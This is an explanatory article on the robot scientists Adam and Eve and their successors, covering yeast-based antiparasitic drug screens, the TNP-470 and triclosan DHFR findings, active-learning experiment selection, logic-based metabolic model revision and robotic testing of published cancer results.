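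In the 2013 screens, the software scored each strain's fitness by dividing its total growth by its shortest doubling time. It then divided the score of the strain with the parasite enzyme by that of the strain with the human enzyme. A compound counted as a hit if this ratio was below 0.5 and more than three standard deviations below the ratio in wells without a compound. The team discarded wells in which every strain grew very badly, because the compound was probably poisonous to yeast in general or had interfered with the light readings.

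Williams and colleagues describe the test as a Boolean function, meaning a rule that combines true-or-false statements. To look for a drug that works on both ordinary and resistant malaria, the rule is:

*slows the ordinary-parasite strain AND slows the resistant-parasite strain AND NOT slows the human strain*

| Ordinary parasite enzyme | Resistant parasite enzyme | Human enzyme | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
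| Slowed | Slowed | Not slowed | Keep |
| Slowed | Not slowed | Not slowed | Reject: resistant parasites would probably survive, as they do with pyrimethamine |
| Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Reject: the compound may block human DHFR or poison cells generally |
| Not slowed | Not slowed | Not slowed | Reject: no visible effect |

Real measurements are less clear-cut than the table. A compound that slows the human strain somewhat can still count as a hit if it slows the parasite strain at least twice as much.

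The strain with the human enzyme is a useful early check for side effects, but it contains only one human protein. A compound that does not inhibit human DHFR could still damage a nerve or liver cell by acting on something else. Tests in yeast cannot show whether a patient's body would absorb the compound, how long it would stay in the blood, or whether it would reach the parasite. The test also depends on the parasite needing the chosen enzyme at the stage of its life when the drug reaches it.

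### What Eve screened

The team built tests for three enzymes. Besides DHFR, they used phosphoglycerate kinase (PGK), which helps cells get energy from sugar, and *N*-myristoyltransferase (NMT), which modifies proteins so they can attach to membranes.

| Disease | Parasite | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | *Plasmodium falciparum* | DHFR, ordinary and drug-resistant |
| Malaria | *Plasmodium vivax* | DHFR, ordinary and drug-resistant; PGK; NMT |
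| Chagas disease | *Trypanosoma cruzi* | DHFR, PGK, NMT |
| African sleeping sickness | *Trypanosoma brucei* | DHFR, PGK, NMT |
| Schistosomiasis | *Schistosoma mansoni* | DHFR, PGK, NMT |
| Leishmaniasis | *Leishmania major* | DHFR |

They also screened DHFR from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Engineering each test took one person about a month and cost around $15,000, which Williams and colleagues say is much faster and cheaper than usual. The method saves time and money by reusing the same yeast, colours and measurements and changing only the target gene.

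Eve tested two collections of compounds against these targets. One was a commercial library of about 14,400 chemically diverse compounds. The other, from Johns Hopkins University, held about 1,600 drugs, most of them approved by regulators in the United States or elsewhere. Finding a new use for a known drug, called repositioning, can save time because researchers often already know how the drug behaves in people.

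Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day, depending on how long the test took. A first screen of this size produces false positives, so Eve retested the hits. Each 384-well plate in this second round held eight compounds at five concentrations, with eight repeats of each, and 64 wells without compound. A real inhibitor should slow the parasite strain more as the concentration rises.

The best early evidence that the hits could affect real parasites comes from tests on *T. brucei*, which causes sleeping sickness and, unlike *P. vivax*, grows well in the laboratory. Bilsland and colleagues selected 36 compounds from the 2013 screen and added them to live parasites at 10 micromolar (µM), the concentration used in the yeast screen. Eighteen compounds killed the parasites and another five severely reduced their growth, a success rate of 64%. The team did not report testing a random selection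 of compounds from the same library, so it is hard to know how much the yeast screen raised the success rate.

Two of the compounds were active at a thousandth of that concentration. The paper says they could kill virtually all the parasites at this dose, but its detailed results show this for only one of the two strains tested. After two days, treated cultures of the other strain still contained 46% and 68% as many parasites as untreated ones.

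The same experiment showed why the choice of enzyme matters. The yeast screen had linked three compounds to PGK alone, and none of them killed the parasites. The team suggested that *T. brucei* may not depend on this form of PGK at the life stage they tested. If so, the yeast test could have worked perfectly and still picked compounds that would not help a patient.

### From an enzyme inhibitor to a medicine

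An enzyme inhibitor is a substance that reduces an enzyme's activity. Researchers often describe its strength by its IC50, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity under particular test conditions, so a lower IC50 means a stronger inhibitor. A hit is a compound that passes a screen. A lead is a compound good enough for chemists to develop further. Williams and colleagues require a lead to have strong activity, low predicted toxicity and a structure that chemists can modify. Most leads never become medicines, which have to work safely in people.

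Eve's two best-known findings, TNP-470 and triclosan, began as hits from the Johns Hopkins collection. Eve could use machine learning to choose which compounds to test next, but the team considered this collection too small for that and had Eve test all of it. Eve found both compounds through automated screening and retesting, so they provide little evidence of how well its machine learning could choose compounds.

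### TNP-470

TNP-470 is a synthetic relative of fumagillin, a substance made by a fungus. Researchers had studied TNP-470 as a cancer drug because it stops new blood vessels from forming, which can starve a tumour. In Eve's tests, it strongly slowed the growth of yeast that depended on *P. vivax* DHFR.

The team then tested TNP-470 directly on the enzymes. Its IC50 was 0.16 µM against *P. vivax* DHFR and more than 165 µM, over 1,000 times higher, against human DHFR. This is strong evidence that TNP-470 selectively inhibits the parasite enzyme. The paper gives no IC50 for a drug-resistant form of the enzyme, although resistance is the main reason for wanting a new DHFR drug. Doctors no longer use DHFR inhibitors as a standard treatment for malaria, but health programmes still give them to over a million children to prevent it.

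TNP-470 and fumagillin were already known to act against malaria parasites in the laboratory, according to earlier reports cited in *Fumagillin and Fumarranol Interact with P. falciparum Methionine Aminopeptidase 2* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2009). Their suspected target was methionine aminopeptidase 2 (MetAP2), an enzyme that trims newly made proteins. Chen and colleagues showed that fumagillin binds to the parasite's version of MetAP2, and that fumagillin and a new relative, fumarranol, worked against malaria in mice. Eve's contribution was therefore a second target for a compound with known antimalarial activity.

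Williams and colleagues argue that parasites should be less likely to become resistant to TNP-470 because it has two targets, and the parasite would have to change both enzymes at once. This holds only if blocking either enzyme alone would kill the parasite at the dose a patient receives. If TNP-470 kills mainly by blocking MetAP2, a change in that enzyme alone could make the parasite resistant. The team did not test how much blocking DHFR contributes to the drug's effect on living parasites.

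The larger obstacle is TNP-470's effect on people. It also irreversibly blocks human MetAP2, which Eve's comparison of DHFR enzymes was not designed to detect. *Angiogenesis inhibitors in clinical development*, a 2004 review of cancer trials, reports that TNP-470 had a half-life in the blood of only minutes, so researchers tried giving it more often or by infusions lasting up to 120 hours. Neurological and psychiatric side effects limited the dose. According to *Identification of fungal natural products with potent inhibition in Toxoplasma gondii*, these problems halted a cancer trial, and a late-stage trial of a related drug, beloranib, ended after patients died. Williams and colleagues call TNP-470 "an approved compound" at one point, but elsewhere they describe it more accurately as a drug investigated against cancer.

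Outside experts were cautious when the results came out in 2015. In Scientific American's *Robot Scientist Discovers Potential Malaria Drug*, the drug-discovery consultant Sean Ekins said companies had already found hundreds of more potent antimalarial compounds. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe thought Eve could save time and money but worried that people would accept its results without checking them. King said he had expected to demonstrate the technology but "didn't expect to actually find any useful compounds".

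Ekins's objection does not affect the finding about DHFR, but it is a good reason not to treat TNP-470 as a promising medicine. A malaria drug has to be safe and easy to give to large numbers of people, many of them young children, and TNP-470 had proved to be neither before Eve tested it. There is no sign that anyone has since developed it for malaria.

### Triclosan

Triclosan is an antibacterial ingredient that has been used in toothpaste, soap and other consumer products. In 2001, researchers reported that it also stops *P. falciparum* from growing in the laboratory. They assumed that it worked as it does in bacteria, by blocking enoyl reductase (ENR), an enzyme used to make fatty acids.

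Later experiments made this explanation doubtful. Malaria parasites multiply first in the liver and then in red blood cells, and they need ENR in the liver but not in the blood. Versions of triclosan that blocked ENR more effectively were also no better at killing the parasites. Triclosan therefore had to work on parasites growing in blood in some other way.

*Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target* (Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the missing target was DHFR. According to Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, the researchers found it almost by chance. In Eve's screen, triclosan had slowed the growth of yeast with DHFR from either malaria parasite, including the drug-resistant forms, but not of yeast with the human enzyme. Eve confirmed the result at concentrations from 1 to 20 µM, and the researchers repeated it by hand with yeast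 on agar plates.

The researchers next tested purified enzymes. Triclosan's IC50 was about 0.78 µM for *P. vivax* DHFR and 17.2 µM for human DHFR, about 22 times higher. This margin is much smaller than TNP-470's, and the *P. vivax* figure is uncertain by about half its value, partly because the enzyme tended to lose activity during preparation. The researchers could not make stable samples of *P. falciparum* DHFR or the drug-resistant form of *P. vivax* DHFR, so their claim that triclosan blocks these enzymes depends on less direct evidence.

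The most informative experiment used living *P. falciparum*. If triclosan kills the parasite by blocking its DHFR, giving it a human DHFR gene should protect it, because triclosan has much less effect on the human enzyme. Parasites with the human gene did tolerate triclosan better, but they were not fully protected. The researchers attributed this to differences in how many copies of the gene each cell carried. The experiment tied DHFR to the parasite's survival, which the TNP-470 study had not done.

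The 2018 result may also explain why earlier studies of triclosan disagreed. Malaria researchers often add the human DHFR gene to parasites as a marker, because it lets the modified parasites survive pyrimethamine. If the result is right, the gene would also have protected those parasites from triclosan, and researchers did not always allow for that.

A computer simulation of how triclosan fits into the enzymes gave weaker support. It predicted binding energies of −7.24 to −7.56 kilocalories per mole for the parasite enzymes and −6.57 for the human one, where a more negative number means tighter binding. A new calculation from these figures gives binding only three to five times tighter for the parasite enzymes than for the human one. The direction agrees with the laboratory result, but such estimates are rough.

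People already knew that triclosan acted on malaria parasites. The new finding, announced in the University of Cambridge's *AI scientist finds that toothpaste ingredient may help fight drug resistant malaria*, was a likely explanation of how. The researchers hoped to develop a drug from triclosan that would work in the liver by blocking ENR and in the blood by blocking DHFR.

They also suggested that having two targets would slow resistance. But blood-stage parasites do not need ENR, so a change in DHFR alone might be enough to protect them. A drug with a different target at each stage could still be useful, especially against *P. vivax*, which has a dormant liver stage.

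Safety is another open question. Bilsland and colleagues called triclosan a "viable non-toxic lead" because people use it in products at concentrations thousands of times higher than its IC50 for *P. vivax* DHFR. That is only modest reassurance, since brushing teeth with a chemical is different from keeping enough of it in the blood to kill parasites. They acknowledged possible long-term hazards and conflicting results in infected mice, in which injections under the skin had worked better than oral doses. Chemists might have to alter the molecule to make it last longer in the body.

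Nobody appears to have published a direct challenge to the DHFR finding or an independent repeat of the key experiments. Some later research still focuses on ENR. *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues* (2023) describes new versions of triclosan designed on a computer to block ENR, and notes that triclosan's harmful effects still need investigation.

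The most recent work uses triclosan to try to stop malaria parasites from developing inside mosquitoes. In *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, Jeena, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put mosquitoes in triclosan-coated glass bottles for an hour. At the highest doses, the number of oocysts, a stage of the parasite that grows on the mosquito's gut, fell by about 86%, while very few mosquitoes died. The researchers used a rodent malaria parasite and did not check whether the mosquitoes could still transmit it.

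Jeena and colleagues cite the 2018 finding about DHFR but did not test it. The possible explanations they list for their result are ENR, changes to the bacteria in the mosquito's gut, and direct binding to proteins on the parasite's surface. Eight years after Eve's finding, the use of triclosan against malaria is still at the laboratory stage, and the newest proposal is to coat surfaces with it rather than give it to patients.

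## How the machines chose which experiment to run next

Eve could test all 1,600 compounds in the Johns Hopkins collection, but most biological questions allow far more experiments than anyone can run. While planning Adam, King, Young and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Robot Scientist Project* that growing about 6,000 deletion strains with every pair of 500 nutrients would take 1.5 billion experiments. That figure counts each pair twice, but even half as many experiments would take about 2,000 years at Adam's planned rate of 1,000 a day.

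Experiments also differ in price. In the main test of the 2004 prototype, the most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, so a robot that chose badly could waste a lot of money as well as time.

King's group treated the choice as an active learning problem, in which the program chooses which data to collect next, whereas most machine learning starts from a finished dataset. On Aberystwyth University's web page about the project, *Robot Scientist*, the team criticises the common practice of running large numbers of experiments and then searching the results for patterns, because many of those experiments are unnecessary.

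### The expected cost of an answer

The prototype's software was ASE-Progol, short for Active Selection of Experiments with Progol. Progol is a program for inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that finds readable logical rules in facts about how things are related. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues described the method in 2001 in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, before they had connected it to a robot.

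The software had to work out which enzyme a gene encodes. Some yeast strains with a deleted gene cannot grow on a basic medium because they can no longer make a compound they need. If adding a nutrient lets the strain grow, the nutrient has probably bypassed the missing step. The lecture slides *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) give the example of yeast without the gene YPR060C, which does not grow on the basic medium or with added chorismate, but grows with added prephenate. Yeast normally makes prephenate from chorismate, so YPR060C probably encodes the enzyme for that step.

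ASE-Progol repeated the following cycle:

1. List the hypotheses that fit the results so far, and give each a probability.
2. List some possible experiments that the robot has not yet run.
3. For each experiment, work out whether the yeast should grow if each hypothesis is true.
4. Estimate the total cost of getting down to one hypothesis if the robot starts with that experiment.
5. Run the experiment with the lowest estimated total.
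6. Discard the hypotheses that predicted the wrong result.

The probabilities came from how much each hypothesis compressed the data. A short hypothesis that accounts for many results compresses the data because stating it takes less space than listing the results. Each extra bit of compression doubled a hypothesis's probability relative to the others.

The estimate in step 4 has a simple logic. The total cost is the price of the experiment, plus whatever the robot must spend afterwards, which depends on the result. In symbols, the lowest expected cost is:

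EC(H, T) = the minimum, over every experiment t in T, of
C(t) + p(t) × EC(H₊, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H₋, T − t)

H is the set of remaining hypotheses and T is the set of available experiments. C(t) is the price of experiment t, and p(t) is the probability that the yeast will grow, which the software finds by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. These hypotheses form H₊, and the ones that predict no growth form H₋. Once only one hypothesis remains, the expected cost is zero.

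The formula refers to itself, so solving it exactly means considering every possible sequence of experiments and results. This is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly when the lists are long. Bryant and colleagues therefore used a shortcut from information theory. A yes-or-no result can at best halve a set of equally likely hypotheses, so eight hypotheses need about three experiments and sixteen need about four. More generally, a hypothesis with probability p(h) needs about −log₂ p(h) experiments to single it out. The software rounded this number up and took the average over the hypotheses in each group:

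J(H) = the sum, over every hypothesis h in H, of p(h) × (−log₂ p(h), rounded up)

It then multiplied this average by the mean price of the other available experiments to estimate the cost of finishing.

### An invented example

Suppose a gene might encode any of four enzymes, and the four hypotheses are equally likely. The robot can start with experiment A or B, and later experiments cost £60 each on average. These figures are made up for illustration.

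| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £10 | £15 |
| Hypotheses that predict growth | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Probability of growth | 25% | 50% |
| If the yeast grows | One hypothesis left, no more experiments | Two left, one more experiment |
| If it does not grow | Three left, two more experiments | Two left, one more experiment |
| Expected total cost | £10 + (0.75 × 2 × £60) = £100 | £15 + (1 × £60) = £75 |

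ASE-Progol would start with B, even though A is the cheapest experiment, because A has a 75% chance of leaving three hypotheses. If the yeast fails to grow in experiment B, the software discards hypotheses 1 and 2, then looks for an experiment that can distinguish 3 from 4.

The estimate is rough. If the yeast grows in experiment B, experiment A would be a cheap way to tell hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 2, but the formula still uses £60 as the cost of the next experiment. It also assumes that the laboratory has the materials for an experiment that splits the remaining hypotheses well.

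Including the price of experiments was fairly unusual. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, found that many methods for working out biological networks minimize the number of experiments, which treats them all as equally expensive. A common rule is to choose the experiment whose predicted results divide the candidate models most evenly. Another is to choose the experiment for which two of the best models predict the most different results. In one comparison using models of signalling in human cells, the second rule needed fewer experiments.

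### Testing the method on a known pathway

King's group tested ASE-Progol on the pathway that yeast uses to make three amino acids, tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. The team's Aberystwyth University web page, *Proof of Principle Experiments*, describes the set-up. Of 16 genes in the pathway, the team used the eight whose removal stopped yeast from growing on the basic medium. Each experiment added one or two of nine nutrients, which gave 45 combinations for each gene and 360 possible experiments. The robot could test four genes in 48 hours, so running them all would have taken about 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would solve most of the genes, and the team set five as the limit.

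King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, report that ASE-Progol cut costs threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest remaining experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random.

The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds because much of it could come from avoiding one very expensive chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate. It cost 9,375 on the team's relative price scale, while the nutrient anthranilate cost 10. Phosphoenolpyruvate alone accounts for about 89% of the average price of a randomly chosen experiment, according to a new calculation from the price list. The cheapest-first rule also avoids it, at least in the early rounds, so the threefold saving over that rule is better evidence that reasoning about the hypotheses helped.

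These costs also cover only chemicals; in the 2001 version of the method, Bryant and colleagues treated yeast strains, electricity and labour as free. In a real laboratory, cutting the chemical bill to a third would reduce the total cost by a much smaller fraction. But ASE-Progol also reached accurate answers in fewer rounds, which saves time whatever the chemicals cost.

The savings had looked even larger in the 2001 simulations, where ASE-Progol's experiments cost 100,000 times less than random ones for some levels of accuracy. Those simulations used a computer model that always gave the right answer. By contrast, King and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the physical robot's growth readings had about 25% noise, mostly because the equipment was not sterile and cultures contaminated one another.

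Noise is a serious problem for any method that works by elimination, because one wrong reading can make the software discard the correct hypothesis. Sverchkov and Craven criticize a related approach for this reason, since it rejects a model after a single contrary result. Probabilistic methods can treat a hypothesis as less likely without ruling it out.

Missing materials also limited what the robot could learn, however well it chose its experiments. It could identify a single enzyme for only three of the eight genes. For each of the other five, it could at best narrow the answer to a group of two to four enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the nutrients needed to tell them apart. The team counted that group as the correct answer.

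### The comparison with people

In 2001, Bryant and colleagues wanted to compare the software with experts but had no suitable record of experts' decisions. By 2004 the team had given the task to nine people, whom the *Nature* paper calls "graduate computer scientists and biologists". According to the passage quoted in Craven, the team counted how many rounds of experiments were needed to reach a given accuracy. The team found no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance.

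Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work*, published the day the results came out, went slightly further, reporting that the robot ran fewer experiments than graduate students and therefore spent less. Both accounts could be true if the robot matched the best of the nine and beat the average. Sverchkov and Craven describe the robot and the students as comparable in cost and number of experiments.

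Nine people are too few to show that the robot was equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The team called these "initial trials". The task also suited a computer, because someone had already written down the pathway, the possible enzymes, the nutrients and their prices, and the player only had to track what each result ruled out. The test is good evidence that software can plan experiments well when people have defined the problem this tightly.

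### How Eve predicted which compounds would work

The prototype tried to eliminate every hypothesis except one, but Eve needed a different method because it was looking for several of the most active compounds in a library. Its software learned a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. Chemists normally use a QSAR to decide which new compounds to make. Eve had no equipment for making compounds, so it used the formula to choose untested ones from the library.

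The software first turned each molecule into a fingerprint, a long row of ones and zeros. Each digit shows whether the molecule contains a particular kind of chain of up to seven linked atoms. Molecules that share many of these chains have similar fingerprints.

The next step was ridge regression, a standard statistical method that gives every position in the fingerprint a weight. The predicted activity is the sum of the weights for the chains that the molecule contains:

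predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is 1 if the chain is present and 0 if absent. The software fits the weights to bring the predictions close to the measured activities, but adds a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, a few unusual compounds could give some chains extreme weights that would not hold for other molecules.

The formula is simple, and it cannot represent two separate chains that work only in combination. Williams and colleagues chose it partly because a computer can recalculate it quickly. It also lets the software calculate how uncertain each prediction is. Predictions are fairly certain for molecules made of chains that Eve has tested often, and uncertain for those with chains it has rarely tested.

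Eve's software gave preference to compounds that combined high predicted activity with high uncertainty. If it tested only those with the highest predicted activity, it might keep picking close relatives of its first hits and miss a better family of molecules. If it tested only the most uncertain ones, it would learn a lot about chemistry but find few drugs. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

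The software chose compounds in batches of 64 because testing one at a time would have been inefficient. Comparing every possible batch would have taken far too long, so it used a greedy strategy, adding the compound that looked best at each step without checking whether a different combination would be better overall.

Williams and colleagues tried the cycle on the DHFR tests with the library of 14,400 compounds. They gave the software results for 4,800 compounds and let it choose from the other 9,600. In each of three rounds, the software chose 96 compounds, Eve retested them in detail, and the software added the results to its data. The team used this work to find the best way to combine the detailed results with those from the quicker first screen. They then used a simulation to find out whether the method saved money.

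### When it pays to stop screening

The team's economic model compares intelligent screening with testing the whole library. Not testing a compound saves money, but the compound might have been a hit, and each cycle of learning and testing has its own cost. The net benefit is the saving from compounds not screened, minus the value of the missed hits, minus the cost of the learning cycles. As a formula:

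net benefit = (n × s) − (m × v) − (k × c)

Here n is the number of compounds not screened and s is the saving on each. The number of missed hits is m, and each is worth v. The number of cycles is k, and each costs c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Eve stops after testing half of a 14,400-compound library. It saves £1 on each of the 7,200 untested compounds, misses five hits worth £500 each, and runs 60 cycles at £40 each. The net benefit is £7,200 − £2,500 − £2,400 = £2,300. If each hit is worth £1,000 instead, the benefit becomes a loss of £200, and testing everything would have been better.

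Measuring the benefit of active learning properly would take thousands of cycles, too many to run physically. Eve had already screened the whole library against DHFR from several parasites, so the team hid those results from the software and revealed each one only when it chose that compound. Sverchkov and Craven describe this as a common way to test active learning without paying for new experiments.

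Williams and colleagues illustrate a run with DHFR from *P. vivax* in which it was best to stop after screening a third to a half of the library, or about 4,800 to 7,200 compounds. They expected the best fraction to screen to be smaller for a larger library. When they varied the costs in the model, intelligent screening was worthwhile under most conditions. It did best when screening was fast and the compounds were expensive relative to the value of a hit.

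That last condition matters because nobody knows in advance how much a hit will be worth. A company that fears missing an important medicine might reasonably pay to screen its whole library, especially if the tests are cheap.

Replaying stored data was a fair way to compare the two strategies because both used the same measurements. But the data came from Eve's first screen, before any retesting, so some of the hits the software found quickly may have been false positives. The comparison also used compounds in a fixed random order, and Williams and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried other orders, such as starting with a chemically diverse selection or using a computer model of the target to pick likely hits. Either might have found hits faster than random order and reduced the advantage of Eve's learning. The simulation therefore shows that Eve's method can beat plain screening,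 but not that it beats other ways of choosing compounds.

### A simpler rule in 2026

The 2026 Chalmers system uses a simpler rule. It generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, each with a weight reflecting how strongly it was associated with the amino acid's level in older data. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system selected the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid. The selection must have involved more than this, because the first seven hypotheses they tested cover only five amino acids, with two each for arginine and glutamate.

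A high weight means the old data suggest a strong link. It does not measure how much the laboratory would learn from a test or what the test would cost. ASE-Progol accounted for both in 2004, so the newer system is a step backwards in this respect.

ASE-Progol's method would not transfer easily to the 2026 system, though. Its hypotheses were rival answers to one question, so a single result could eliminate several of them. The 2026 hypotheses mostly concern different combinations of nutrients and harmful chemicals. Learning whether arginine changes the effect of caffeine reveals little about whether lysine protects yeast from too much sugar. A better rule would have to estimate how valuable each answer would be, which is harder than counting the hypotheses it would rule out.

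Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that running the system on a larger scale will require selecting hypotheses strictly to get the most information from each run. They suggest using decision theory, information theory and economic models.

The system can still save money by checking whether someone has already done an experiment. It stores its hypotheses and results in a shared, searchable format. One hypothesis predicted that more of the amino acid proline would make yeast less resistant to formic acid. The team had already grown yeast with both substances in another experiment, where proline was a negative control (a treatment predicted to have no effect). The stored data showed no fall in resistance, so the team could give the hypothesis a lower priority without growing more yeast.

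## Improving computer models of yeast: Eve's later work and Genesis

Adam tested hypotheses about single genes, and Eve searched for single compounds. King's group then took on the harder task of improving a whole computer model, in which hundreds or thousands of parts affect one another. Adam's mistake about BCY1 had shown that leaving regulators out of a model can lead to wrong conclusions.

Model revision works as a loop. Software uses the model to predict how a yeast strain will grow, and a robot grows the strain. If the result differs from the prediction, the software looks for changes to the model that would correct the error, such as adding a reaction or removing a link between two genes. Several changes may work equally well, so the next experiment should be one for which the altered models predict different results.

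When a prediction fails, it is hard to tell which assumption is wrong, because each prediction depends on many. Tiukova and colleagues cite the Duhem thesis from the philosophy of science, which holds that an experiment can count against a group of hypotheses but never against one alone. They argue that AI systems now handle this problem better than people do, but the group's studies of model revision did not compare AI systems with people.

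### The switch from sugar to ethanol

Yeast growing on glucose first ferments it into ethanol. When the glucose runs out, the cells switch to respiration and use the ethanol as food. Biologists call this switch the diauxic shift. It changes the activity of many genes, and researchers study it partly because cancer cells also change how they use sugar.

In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning accelerate systems biology model*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) describe using Eve to improve a model of the shift. The model connected a network of metabolic reactions, like Adam's, to a regulatory network whose links showed which proteins raise or lower the activity of which genes.

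Other researchers had compiled the starting version of the regulatory part from hundreds of scientific articles. It had 206 genes and 712 links, according to a new calculation from the paper's figures. Few of these links were false, but many real ones were missing. The model predicted that almost every deletion strain would still go through the shift.

| Cycle | Change to the model | Deletion strains used as a test | Result |
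|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software added genes and links, using existing data | 192 | More accurate than the starting model |
| 2 | Software removed links, using either 80 planned or 80 random experiments | 281 | Both new versions more accurate than the model from cycle 1 |
| 3 | None: Eve compared the two versions from cycle 2 | 81 | The version from planned experiments was more accurate |

Two programs planned the experiments in the second cycle. The first ran the model forwards to estimate how active each gene should be and how the yeast should grow, and backwards from a measured growth curve to find the gene activity that would best explain it. The model was probably wrong where the two estimates for a gene differed most, so Eve grew the strain without that gene. The second program looked for regulators that connect genes switching on during the shift with genes switching off.

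Eve recorded growth curves for 45 hours, with at least eight repeats of each strain, and tracked how quickly the yeast used up its glucose. Another program then tried removing links from the model, keeping a removal only if it improved the model's predictions of how fast the strains grew after the shift.

The final model had 298 genes and 1,760 links, an increase of 45% in genes and 147% in links. The software must have added the new genes and links in the first cycle, when it analysed existing data, because in the second cycle it could only remove links. Eve's measurements were used to prune and test the enlarged model, not to add to it.

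The comparison between planned and random experiments was reasonably fair, because the team drew the random genes from known regulators rather than the whole genome. It is good evidence that choosing experiments carefully improves a model faster. However, it involved only one random set, and the 81 strains in the final test were those on which the two versions of the model disagreed most. Testing those strains is an efficient way to find out which version is better, but it probably exaggerates how much the versions differ across yeast strains in general. All the improvements were statistically significant, so they were probably real, but not necessarily large.

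Adding the gene TIS11 to the model was partly a mistake. The software included it because its protein has a zinc finger, a structure common in proteins that switch genes on and off. But TIS11 belongs to a family that acts later, on the RNA copies that cells make from genes. Coutant and colleagues write that a human biologist would have left it out, and that including it pointed to a possible role for RNA processing in the shift. This is a useful lead, but the model can't test it because it doesn't include RNA processing.

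The cycles were only partly automated. Coutant and colleagues estimate that a radically better model would need hundreds or thousands of cycles, and note that most research of this kind does not complete even one. They also found that growth curves were reliable but not very informative.

### Using logic to find missing reactions

The 2019 software revised the links between genes and left the metabolic reactions alone. LGEM+, a later program from King's group, looks for reactions that are missing. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2023), in *LGEM+*, explain how it translates Yeast8, a standard model with 4,058 reactions, into logical rules. The two most important kinds are:

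*starting molecules present AND a suitable enzyme available → reaction active*

*reaction active → products present*

Other statements list the cell's genes and the nutrients around it. An automated theorem prover, software that checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, then tries to prove that the cell can make every compound it needs. If there is a proof, LGEM+ predicts growth. To simulate a deletion strain, LGEM+ replaces the statement that a gene is present with the statement that the gene is absent, and runs the prover again.

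The team compared the predictions for 1,056 deletions with published data on which strains grow. LGEM+ predicted that 72 deletions would stop growth, but 41 of those strains had grown. Each of these errors suggests that the model lacks something the real cell has.

To find out what the model is missing, LGEM+ works backwards from growth. If T is the model and G is growth, the prover searches for a hypothesis H such that T and H together imply G. This is abduction by pure logic. It was too slow for Adam, but modern theorem provers can do it with a model of the whole metabolism. If H is, for example, that a certain compound is present in one compartment of the cell, the model probably lacks a reaction that makes it there. If H is that an enzyme is still available, another gene may be able to replace the deleted one.

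LGEM+ produced 2,094 hypotheses, of which 681 had one of these two useful forms. The team then checked them in two ways. The first was flux balance analysis, a standard method that calculates how much material flows through each reaction. It assumes that the cell makes each compound exactly as fast as it uses it up:

S × v = 0

S is a table of how much of each compound each reaction makes or uses, and v is the list of reaction rates. Of the 681 hypotheses, 118 were compatible with a balanced set of rates. Fourteen passed the second check, which required that adding the hypothesis to the model correct more predictions than it spoiled.

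Even among those 14 hypotheses, several are doubtful. They concern the pathway for making the amino acid arginine. LGEM+ had predicted that strains lacking certain genes in this pathway could not grow without added arginine, and the published growth data disagreed. But earlier studies of those genes had found that such strains cannot make arginine. The model may therefore have been right and the growth data wrong, in which case these hypotheses would correct errors the model did not make. Gower and colleagues suggest testing these cases in the laboratory.

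LGEM+ also predicts growth less accurately than flux balance analysis. Of the 161 deletions that stopped growth, LGEM+ identified 31 and flux balance analysis identified 72. One reason is that the model lists no enzyme for 35% of its reactions, so no deletion can switch them off. The advantage of LGEM+ is that its failed proofs lead directly to hypotheses.

In an extended version also titled *LGEM+*, Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2026) add a method for designing experiments and try it on yeast without the gene PFK2. The group has also developed RIMBO, a standard format for recording each change to a model and the reason for it. Gower explains that researchers often release many changes at once, which makes it hard to trace any one back to the hypothesis behind it.

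### Testing published cancer findings

Biologists build models from published results, so errors in the literature can end up in the models. King's group used Eve to check some published results on breast cancer. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*. Software searched 12,260 papers and extracted about 35,925 statements of the form "this drug changes the activity of this gene". The team narrowed these to 74 that involved important genes and easily available cancer drugs or dietary supplements.

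Two teams tested the statements in the same laboratory, months apart. Eve added each drug to two kinds of breast cancer cell, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, and left it for 24 hours. The teams then measured how much RNA the cells had made from the gene in question, which indicates how active the gene is.

| Term | What the result had to show | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | At least one team found a significant change in at least one kind of cell | 43 |
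| Reproducible | The change went in the published direction, in the same kind of cell as in the original paper | 6 |
| Robust | The change went in the published direction, in a different kind of cell | 16 |

Roper and colleagues add the last two rows and report 22 successes. Both rows include the result that the cancer drug SAHA reduced the activity of CCND1, a gene involved in cell division, so the successes cover 21 different statements out of 74, or 28%. The SAHA result was also the strongest, because both teams found it in both kinds of cell.

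"Repeatable" is a weak standard, since a statement could meet it even if the change went in the opposite direction from the published one. For example, the original paper reported that resveratrol, a plant compound sold as a supplement, increased the activity of the gene PTEN, but in Eve's experiments the activity decreased in both kinds of cell. Some of the successes could also be due to chance. Each statement had up to four opportunities to pass the 0.05 threshold, across two teams and two kinds of cell. If none of the drugs had an effect, about 14 of the 74 statements could still pass at least once, and about seven of those would match the published direction, according to a new calculation that treats the tests as independent.

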